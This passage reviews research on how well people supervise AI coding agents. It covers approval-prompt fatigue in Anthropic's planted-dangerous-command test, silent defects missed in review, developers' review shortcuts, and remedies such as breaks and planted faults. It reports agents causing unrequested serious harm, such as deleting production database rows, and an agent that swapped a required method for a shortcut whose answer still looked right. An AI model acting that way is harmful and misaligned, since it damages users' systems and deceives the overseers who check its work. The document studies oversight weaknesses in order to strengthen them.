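The main finding is that agents harm understanding, but some of the questions matter more for supervision than others. A reviewer has the code in front of her, so she seldom needs to remember which snippet is hers. She does need to know what a piece of code is for, and students who used the agent did much worse on questions about this. In the shop, a reviewer without that knowledge wouldn't know why the code contains a rule about sale goods. She also needs to predict what an edit will do, and the groups did almost equally well on those questions. Balepur and colleagues thought the prediction questions might have been too easy, or that working with an agent might still teach people how a website behaves.

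The students then had to add features to their game without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. Those who had used the agent started with better code but understood it less, and a statistical analysis suggested that these two effects cancelled out.

Some students reviewed the agent's work more carefully than others. The seven who sometimes accepted its edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with about 62% for the six who sometimes let edits through by sending the next request. The careful reviewers had also done better on an initial web programming test, so care may not explain the whole difference. Even they knew less about their code than the average student who had used the chatbot.

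Users of the agent generally knew their understanding was weak, and their ratings of it tended to match their scores. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." This awareness is mildly encouraging, since a supervisor who knows she doesn't understand a change can ask for help. But most users still preferred the agent.

This experiment lasted about two hours and measured how well people knew one program rather than their general programming skill. Letting an agent write the code left people knowing less about that code, but the experiment doesn't show whether supervising agents for a year makes someone a worse programmer.

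A company's records might not show the problem either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data people use to follow the spread of AI mostly capture how workers use skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether new workers are gaining any. A firm's output could rise for years while its junior programmers learned little. The paper claims only that this would be hard to detect with existing measurements, not that it is already happening on a large scale.

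### Doing a task and judging someone else's work

All of these studies tested what people could do or remember without the machine. Supervising also involves judging what the machine has done, which is a different skill. Many people can tell that a song is out of tune without being able to sing it. A person's ability to do a task could therefore decline much more than their ability to supervise it.

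An invented example from colonoscopy shows how this might work. A doctor working alone finds 75 of 100 polyps. An AI aid marks 85, and she finds ten of the 15 it misses, so together they find 95. If her own ability then falls by a fifth, she finds only 60 alone. With the aid, she finds eight of the 15 it misses, so the total drops from 95 to 93.

So the loss would hardly matter as long as the aid worked. If it broke down, the full loss would affect patients, because she would find 15 fewer polyps than before. A test of unaided performance is therefore a good guide to how well people can take over, but it can exaggerate how much worse they have become at catching a working machine's mistakes.

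The two abilities also overlap. The doctor has to find the polyps that the aid misses with the same skill she used before she had the aid. Someone reviewing an agent's code can run tests and look up unfamiliar functions, but she still has to recognise when a result makes no sense. This probably matters most for silent defects, where she has no failing test to help her locate the problem.

Losing the ability to diagnose errors, or never gaining it, would matter a great deal when supervising agents. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in that ability, and Casner's pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. Neither experiment involved supervising an agent, so the results don't show how many of an agent's mistakes a less skilled supervisor would miss.

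### Does supervising build its own skill?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An optimist could reply that people get better at supervising agents with practice. They might learn which tasks an agent tends to get wrong, what a bad plan looks like, and when to stop an agent instead of correcting it. A manager who hasn't written code for ten years may still be good at spotting a project in trouble.

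Supervising a machine could plausibly erode the skill needed to step in, and experiments on mistakes in agents' work are a first, rough test of this. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 participants complete six tasks each with an agent, two of which involved a silent defect. People who said they had more experience with AI agents were no more likely to resolve the defects than people with less. If ordinary use built a strong skill at supervising, the experienced users should have done better.

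The test isn't decisive. With only 36 people, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The participants also reported their own experience, and a person can use agents every day without checking the agents' work closely. Frequent users might also have become better at supervising and worse at programming, so the changes cancelled out.

Participants in the same experiment did better in the second round of tasks, resolving 18 of 35 silent defects compared with 10 of 36 in the first. This alone doesn't show that practice made them more skilled, because by the second round they may have guessed that some of the work contained hidden defects and looked harder for them.

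The pilots' experience is another reason for doubt. They had spent an average of around 13,000 hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, so they were very experienced at supervising a machine. Those who said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues thought such training might cover only a few familiar failures. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had switched off a warning system that the pilots had learned to supervise with, but supervisors also need to be able to step in when warnings fail.

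A proper test would follow two similar groups of programmers for several months, one writing code themselves and the other supervising agents that write it. At the end, both groups would write code unaided and review agent-written code with known faults, including kinds they hadn't seen before. The supervisors might be worse at writing code but better at reviewing it. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, so the claim that people gain a lasting skill from supervising agents remains untested.

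Supervisors may learn slowly because they often don't get the feedback that Bainbridge thought people need to learn from practice. If the shop's owner approves deleting the sale rule and discovers the mistake months later, she may not connect it with that approval. She can learn from an agent's obvious failures, but when she doesn't notice a defect, she learns only that approving the work seemed fine.

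## What happens when people approve an agent's actions one by one?

With a permission prompt, the agent waits while the supervisor judges a single action. This removes most of the difficulties that Bainbridge's operators faced, so if people can supervise agents reliably at all, you might expect them to do so here.

People did very badly in a large test of approving an agent's actions one by one, which Anthropic published in August 2026. The test appeared in the post that announced auto mode as the new default for many Claude Code users.

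### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

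The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check that replaces the user in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the rest of this table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
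| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the check, they would have blocked 943 between them, only six more than the check alone. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Chance cannot explain a result this low. With so many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way.

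### How much of the failure was fatigue?

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue. The check's own block rate stayed flat, so the later commands probably weren't harder to recognise.

But the decline explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, 83% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. About 179 testers would have blocked the command instead of 143, so the decline accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 wrong approvals. It would matter more to a developer who answers hundreds of prompts a day, because most of her prompts come after the fiftieth, but approval would be a poor safeguard even without the decline.

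The decline is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the command's position. Perhaps the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, and would have missed the command at any point.

However, testers who have used coding agents for months may already be in the habit of approving actions when a session starts. In that case, approval fatigue would explain more of the failure than the decline within a session suggests.

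### Did the testers fail to see the danger?

Anthropic reports how often testers refused the dangerous command but not how often they refused ordinary ones. Without that false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether testers had trouble distinguishing dangerous commands from ordinary ones (low sensitivity) or needed strong evidence before refusing any command (a strict response criterion).

Both are possible, depending on how often the testers refused ordinary prompts. If they refused 3%, the share that Claude Code users refuse, their sensitivity (d') would be only about 0.8, and they would have had real trouble telling the commands apart. If they refused one in 1,000, it would be about 2.0, and they would have been fairly good at telling the commands apart but would have needed overwhelming evidence before saying no.

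The average would also be about 14% if one tester in seven read the prompt properly and the other six clicked without looking.

Even users who read the prompt may be unable to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands, not what the commands will do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may be outside the prompt. For example, uploading a file may be fine unless the agent copied customer records into it earlier.

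This should have been less of a problem for the testers, since their command was clearly dangerous. But Anthropic's post gives no examples, and a danger that is clear to a security engineer may not be clear to everyone who writes code. It is also slightly unclear who the testers were, since the post calls them professional testers but the chart caption calls them paid developers.

### Would people take more care with their own work?

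The testers had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have recognised the command and reasoned that it couldn't hurt anything in a test environment. Working developers appear to think this way. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 107 practitioners, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees said they paid less attention to prompts there. The testers may also have wanted to finish and get paid. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

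Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was justifying a change to its product and had built the check that did so well. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had made more modest claims for an earlier version of the check. That version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, and the report called it "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully approves every action by hand. The August test doesn't contradict this, because it suggests that few people approve actions that carefully.

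There is some evidence from real work. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Those users did have something to lose, and they still failed to stop the harm. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not flag sessions from both groups equally often. The comparison shows that serious harm gets through manual approval in practice, but it doesn't show how often, or that the prompts caused the difference.

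### An experiment where people did better

People can do much better than 14%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people without software backgrounds to approve or deny each of an assistant's 18 actions on a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

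Participants blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. From these two rates, which Yan measured, we can estimate the participants' sensitivity at about 1.8. Their approval also depended on the kind of overreach. 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

The task was easier in several ways. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money. Nearly two in five actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to expect something to refuse. They also answered only 18 prompts, spending about eight seconds on each. Overreach isn't necessarily dangerous, though, and someone who approves a $25 airport lounge pass may simply want one. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most,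 but together they suggest that asking people to approve actions doesn't inevitably lead to a low catch rate.

Another part of Yan's experiment gives a reason to doubt that asking people less often would fix approval fatigue. A group of 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then answered about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything one by one.

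That comparison is a little unfair, because people who had ruled out an action never saw a prompt for it. But even with automatic refusals included, the group with rules let through 60% of all overreach. Yan's data don't explain why. Before the simulated day, participants had also said how the assistant should handle various actions. They later saw prompts for 56 cases of overreach that they had said it should never carry out, and they approved 24 of them.

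### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. These rates look like strong evidence of inattention. Anthropic acknowledged in the August post that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it took the high rate as a sign that many users click reflexively.

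They may well do so, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, which is a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users.

Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, one of which is dangerous, and each approves 97%. The first user reads every prompt and refuses the dangerous command along with 29 harmless ones she doesn't want, perhaps because the agent is taking a clumsy approach. The second refuses 30 at random without reading any, so he has a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous command. You can only tell these users apart by knowing which prompts they refused, so the test with a planted command is much more informative than the approval rate.

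The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. The share of refused prompts fell by more than half, perhaps because users became less careful. But the agent may also have improved and made fewer requests worth refusing. The mix of prompts has probably changed too, because users can tell Claude Code to stop asking about particular commands. If they do this mostly for routine commands, the remaining prompts should be riskier and the approval rate should fall. If the most impatient users turn prompts off altogether, the remaining users should be more careful, which should also lower the rate.

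### Why do people reject so many plans?

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. The rejections at least show that users don't approve everything an agent proposes.

Some of the gap may have nothing to do with attention, because a plan contains many decisions and a prompt usually contains one. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, and a user objects to any given step 3% of the time. If her objections are independent and she rejects the plan whenever she objects to any step, she will reject about 39% of plans, even though she judges each step as strictly as she judges a prompt.

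Plans also come at a better time, before the agent has started. Sending one back disrupts little, whereas refusing a command interrupts work that is half done. A plan is mostly about what the user wants, which she can judge better than the effects of a command. Users who ask for a plan have usually decided to read it, while approval prompts appear whether or not users want them.

A rejected plan is also often just a request for changes. The user may prefer a different design or have remembered another requirement. The 39% therefore doesn't show that people found danger in two plans out of five, or that they would notice a dangerous step if a plan contained one. In the shop example, a user could reject a plan three times over the wording of an error message and then accept a fourth version without noticing that it removes the rule about sale goods.

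### Getting used to prompts

Other software showed people too many permission prompts before agents did. Researchers have found that people respond less to security warnings that keep appearing without consequence, an effect psychologists call habituation.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises older studies of permission requests and warnings. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people paid attention to, or understood, the permissions that phone apps requested on installation. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. In 2013, however, Akhawe and Felt found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design.

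Permission prompts probably encourage habituation more than browser warnings do. A browser usually warns people because it has found something suspicious about a website. An agent asks for permission because an action belongs to a certain type, such as running a command, and nearly all actions of that type are harmless. Users therefore learn, correctly, that prompts seldom matter. People also search less carefully when they rarely find anything, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

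Habituation could also last longer than the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's watchers recovered after a half-hour break, but a habit formed over months of approval prompts would probably remain after a night's rest.

A third of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had been quite worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

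In the same survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Only one in seven of Anthropic's testers, who were a different group, stopped a clearly dangerous command, which is hard to explain if nearly half of developers read every prompt carefully. People may overestimate how carefully they read. They may also save their care for certain prompts, since 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it depends on recognising a risky request at a glance.

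Some proposed systems learn from a user's past approvals what to allow in future. Salerno and colleagues conclude that if she approved those requests because she was tired or in a hurry, the system will wrongly treat the approvals as her preferences.

Many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. According to Anthropic, almost half of the people actively using Claude Code in a terminal in June 2026 had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python command lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. About 62% of users had at some point told Claude Code to skip its permission checks or to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

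*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 105 of the 290 reports it studied partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompts hadn't given the user enough information to decide, and a few reports involved both problems. The reports show that inattention isn't the only reason review fails, but they can't be used to measure how risky it is to turn prompts off, because people seldom write a report when nothing goes wrong.

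### Do experienced users supervise less?

Someone who stops answering approval prompts may still be watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used Claude Code records to examine how people's habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

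Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, the period from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

In Anthropic's interpretation, people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder is more sceptical in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

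That objection isn't very strong by itself, since half of turns last less than about 45 seconds and most probably don't need an interruption. A better objection is that the interruption rate doesn't count refused prompts, which interruptions may have replaced. Suppose a beginner answers five prompts in a turn and has a 3% chance of refusing each. She will refuse at least one in about 14% of turns. If she later turns off the prompts and interrupts 9% of turns instead of 5%, her interruption rate nearly doubles, but she steps in less often overall.

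People interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, people were supplying missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had all the help they needed. Anthropic doesn't report these shares by level of experience. If they were the same at every level, beginners would interrupt to supply corrections or missing information in about 1.6% of turns, and experienced users in about 2.9%.

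Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product's settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action. The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data covered people who signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication must have averaged about five a day.

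The two readings are compatible, because a person can move from approving to watching and also supervise less in total. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a 2026 study of developers, proposes, as a hypothesis for later research, that developers who watch an agent and interrupt it when needed read its approval requests less closely. That would be reasonable if they caught the same mistakes by watching, but the study also found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

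Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less supervision, because even a good supervisor would rarely need to correct a good agent. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have paid less attention, or had less to correct. The better measure of supervision is the share of the agent's mistakes that people catch, which Anthropic measured only for testers answering prompts. If ordinary users catch as few dangerous commands as those testers did, the prompts are a weak safeguard, and an experienced user who turns them off could make up for the loss without watching the agent very well.

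## Do people find the mistakes in an agent's finished work?

A developer who approves every permission prompt without reading it can still catch the agent's mistakes when she reviews the finished work. She can see the whole change and run the code as often as she likes. If people still miss mistakes during this review, fading attention is unlikely to be the main reason.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested this in *Looks Fine to Me*. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they checked less once the AI had done well for a while, or looked only at whether the result worked. One started checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". The researchers therefore wanted to compare obvious mistakes with subtle ones.

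### The experiment

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions for software a gym might use. A written brief listed the requirements for each function. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. Their code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it. The researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

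Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed the checks for the third. The order varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. One person never started their last silent-defect task, which left 71 cases.

One of the tasks was to work out each member's bill. An approved charge should add to the total, a refund should reduce it, and a cancelled charge should leave it unchanged. The agent's code ignored refunds as well as cancelled charges. If the gym charged a member £40 and then refunded it, the code gave a total of £40 instead of zero.

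Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the mistake. Testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, would not reveal it either, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A participant had to test a charge and a refund together, or notice the mistake in the code.

Nine of the 12 people who got this defect fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed the hardest defect, in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. A class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven don't overlap, but the code merged them, and a test would reveal this only if one class started the minute another ended. Between 25% and 50% of people fixed each of the other four defects. The overall figure, 28 of 71 or 39%, depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how often people catch agents' mistakes in general.

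### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond what the experiment required. In 40 they checked something relevant to the task, and in 35 of those the check produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without following this sequence, at least one of them by reading the code and editing it directly.

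The same figures show how each case ended.

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| No checking beyond the required checks | 6 |
| Only general checking, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

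In 28 of the 43 failures, people checked the work but missed the defect because their checks weren't aimed at it. They relied on the required checks alone in only six failures.

The interviews suggest that good checking depended on noticing which requirements hadn't been tested. One participant saw that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, as the brief required. They tried it, and the code failed. Another asked the agent to write tests and then ran them. That can work, but an agent that has misunderstood, for example, how refunds work may repeat the mistake in its tests, so the person still has to think about what the tests leave out.

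The difference may be smaller than it looks in the table. The researchers classified each case from messages, test runs and other recorded actions, which would show little of how closely a participant read the code or how hard they thought about it. Some of the 23 cases of general checking could therefore include careful reading that missed the defect.

### Inattention or poorly aimed checking?

A vigilance decrement would have lowered detection in the second round. Instead, detection rose.

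| | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking of their own | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect that way | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 (28%) | 18 (51%) |

Participants were about equally likely to check in both rounds, so more frequent checking does not explain their improvement. The researchers concluded that participants chose more relevant checks and interpreted the results better. The evidence for better interpretation is stronger. When participants had evidence of the defect in front of them, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The increases in relevant checks and in evidence that revealed the defect were small enough to be due to chance.

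Seeing their results between rounds probably helped participants. One had thought all three solutions were good, learned that one had failed, and suspected "a trap in the questions". Somebody who expects a trap will take a strange total as a sign of a fault, when earlier she might have assumed she had misread the brief. She would then be more willing to report a fault (a looser response criterion), but not necessarily better at telling faulty work from sound work.

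People missed 72% of the silent defects in the first round, before they had been checking the work for long, so a decline in attention over time can't explain most of the failures. However, the experiment wasn't designed to measure vigilance, and the feedback could have hidden some decline.

Inattention in a looser sense may still have played a part. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to be worth much effort, and someone who wanted to finish quickly might rerun the supplied example. But while a break might help a tired or bored reviewer, a reviewer who doesn't know what to test could be wide awake and still never think of trying a refund.

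In four of the six tasks, the agent's code was faulty at first. Real reviewers may do worse if their agents fail less often, because of the low-prevalence effect. They could also do better, because they will have to deal with any faults they miss and probably know the code's purpose better than somebody who has just read a one-page brief.

### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, participants rated their confidence that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, the average rating was 4.12 when they failed and 4.30 when they succeeded. In the second round, after they had seen their results, the averages were still close, at 3.94 and 4.22.

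Participants' confidence hardly fell when their code was wrong, so a manager who asked them which changes needed a second look would have learned very little. They may not have been too confident overall, though. If they ended up with correct code in all the other tasks, about 80% of their finished work was right, and a confidence rating of about four out of five might be reasonable, although these ratings aren't probabilities.

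Asking people how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on a five-point scale for the task where they fixed the defect. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't check more than others. Finding a defect may also make people feel they were thorough.

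Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of the difference may be the time it took to fix the defect once they had found it. More time alone was not enough, since people spent longer on the overlapping classes, where only one of 12 succeeded, than on the bills, where nine did.

Successful participants also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch were a reliable sign of success.

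People with more programming skill fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But the pattern makes sense, since experienced programmers would know that boundaries and duplicate records often cause trouble, and would test them. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with agents made no measurable difference to the share of defects people fixed.

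### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Overall, the experiment did not find that participants examined the agent's work more closely after seeing it fail. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after the failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had produced one correct piece of code in between. Perhaps the failure put people on their guard and a single success made them relax again. Automation complacency would lead to the same pattern.

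This is only suggestive, because the 11 cases came from six people, and a few weak programmers among them could have produced most of the difference. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), though it remained when the researchers accounted for task difficulty. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the two groups fixed 13 defects between them but 40% of 35 is 14. One more success among the 11 cases would double that group's rate.

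### The shortcuts developers describe

A laboratory experiment with planted defects can't show how people review work they care about. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the 17 never deliberately followed the agent's reasoning while it worked. Reviewing the finished result was the kind of oversight they discussed most, and they had developed four shortcuts for it.

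Some developers judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. A plan for the gym's bills could include "subtract refunds" while the code ignored them. Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, although passing tests by definition cannot reveal a silent defect. One developer argued that if people wrote good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code at all. That may be true, but somebody would have to think in advance of testing a bill with a refund.

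The third shortcut was to skim the code or the agent's summary for anything that looked odd. The fourth was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". However closely they read, they could not have known which lines an experienced Go programmer would question. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, which helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

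Developers didn't always use these shortcuts. One read and approved every line of code that was going into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on them to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that these are "not lazy shortcuts" but necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone could fully review. Still, passing tests are no better as evidence just because nobody can check everything.

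Interviews can show how people say they work, but not how many mistakes they miss. These developers were also heavy users at well-funded companies. They mostly gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch them. Agents can now work alone for much longer.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which questioned developers at two points in time, also found that the balance of their work shifted from creating code towards verifying it, though they didn't report reviewing more code. The developers used coding assistants in general, not specifically agents, and the finding doesn't show how good their reviews were.

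### A correct answer from the wrong method

The right test would have exposed the defect in the gym's billing task, but Passi and Singh describe a case where checking the answer would not have been enough. They followed a team in a computational biology laboratory as it tested how well agents did ordinary scientific work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results across the group.

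Instead, the agent used one fly with a lot of data to stand in for all of them. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the range the team had set as correct. If five flies moved at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres a second, their average would be 10. An agent that looked only at the third fly would also get 10, but one that looked only at the fifth would get 14.

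The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The shortcut does no harm if only this one number matters, but a scientist also needs to know how much the flies differ and will want to reuse the method on the next set of flies.

Even an expert's well-chosen check catches only some mistakes. When an agent analysed how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, so the plot quickly shows whether the analysis is using the right data. It would not reveal a counting error that shifts every label by one frame, because the lines would still alternate.

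Passi and Singh describe a set of cases but give no error rates. The team was evaluating agents, so it had good reason to look for faulty methods. A scientist who only wanted the result might not have looked. Cases like these also include only mistakes that somebody found.

### What checking costs

People may also check the wrong things because checking is tiring. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 60 people did three Python tasks without AI or with one of three kinds of AI help: suggestions inside the code, a chat window, or a more structured way of asking. All three used the same AI model, so differences between them came from the design of the tool.

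In a study by Fan and colleagues, AI help made people faster, improved their code and reduced their workload, but it also gave them output to check and repair. The researchers combined signs of this extra work, including failed runs, repeated rewriting, pauses and the time taken to get the code to run, into an index of "verification load". Stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the index statistically accounted for part of the rise. So help that makes each task easier could still leave a person more tired after several tasks.

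Some of what the index counts may be good reviewing. In Dissanayake's experiment, people who fixed silent defects spent more of their time not typing, and long pauses add to a person's verification load. A tool that lowered the load may have made checking easier or led people to check less.

Whether AI help reduces the effort of programming also seems to depend on the task. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased people's workload when they had to understand existing code, regardless of the code's length or their experience. The paper's explanation is that they still had to understand the code, and now also had to compare the AI's answers with their own understanding. Reviewing an agent's work is more like this task than like writing a short program with an assistant.

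Neither experiment tested people supervising an agent that works alone. Fan and colleagues mostly studied a single session, and their tasks had known correct answers. Their results give a reason to check whether a developer who reviews agents' work all day misses more defects by the evening, but nobody has yet shown that this happens.

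## What keeps a human supervisor attentive and able to act?

The right remedy depends on what went wrong. The supervisor may have stopped paying attention, not understand what the agent is doing, lack the skill to judge it, or have little reason to check carefully. Rest might help a developer whose reviewing gets worse by the evening, but it won't help one who never thinks of testing a refund.

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures, some for companies that build agents and some for organisations that use them. They drew most from older research on automation and on how people use computers, and mark two as their own proposals. The list is a good guide to what people have suggested, but researchers have tried few of the measures on people supervising AI agents.

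### Breaks, rotation and shifts

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break fully restored people's performance after half an hour of watching. Alternating like this is expensive, because an employer would need two people for every screen.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotation and shifts, which take less staff time than rest breaks. Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. The person keeps working, but Mackworth's result doesn't show that other demanding work restores attention as well as a break does. Shifts divide a long or high-stakes task among several people. They need a handover, which Bainbridge's plant operators managed by coming in early. If the supervisors of a long-running agent changed every two hours and each arrived 15 minutes early, the overlap would add an eighth to the staff time.

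None of the experiments on supervising agents described so far tested breaks. Breaks would probably help most when someone follows a log for a long time. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, they could have prevented few of the wrong approvals, because testers did badly from the start.

### Planted faults

Airport security officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, but they almost never see a real one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a recorded image of a threat into the image of a passenger's bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, the officer gets a message when she finds a projected image, when she misses one by not responding in time, and when she reports a threat that the software didn't insert. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace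 the idea of threat image projection to a 1964 discussion by Broadbent of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

Planted threats should help by making threats more common, so that the officer becomes more willing to report one, and by giving her feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

The formula for the best response criterion gives a rough idea of how large the first effect could be. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's changes is faulty, and a reviewer with a d' of 2.68 treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. With the best criterion, she misses about 65% of the faulty changes. Adding four planted faults to every 100 changes lowers her best criterion from 1.71 to 1.11, and she then misses about 41%. However, she also raises about seven false alarms per 1,000 sound changes instead of one. Real reviewers may adjust less, but the direction fits experiments in which people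 who had practised with frequent signals later detected more.

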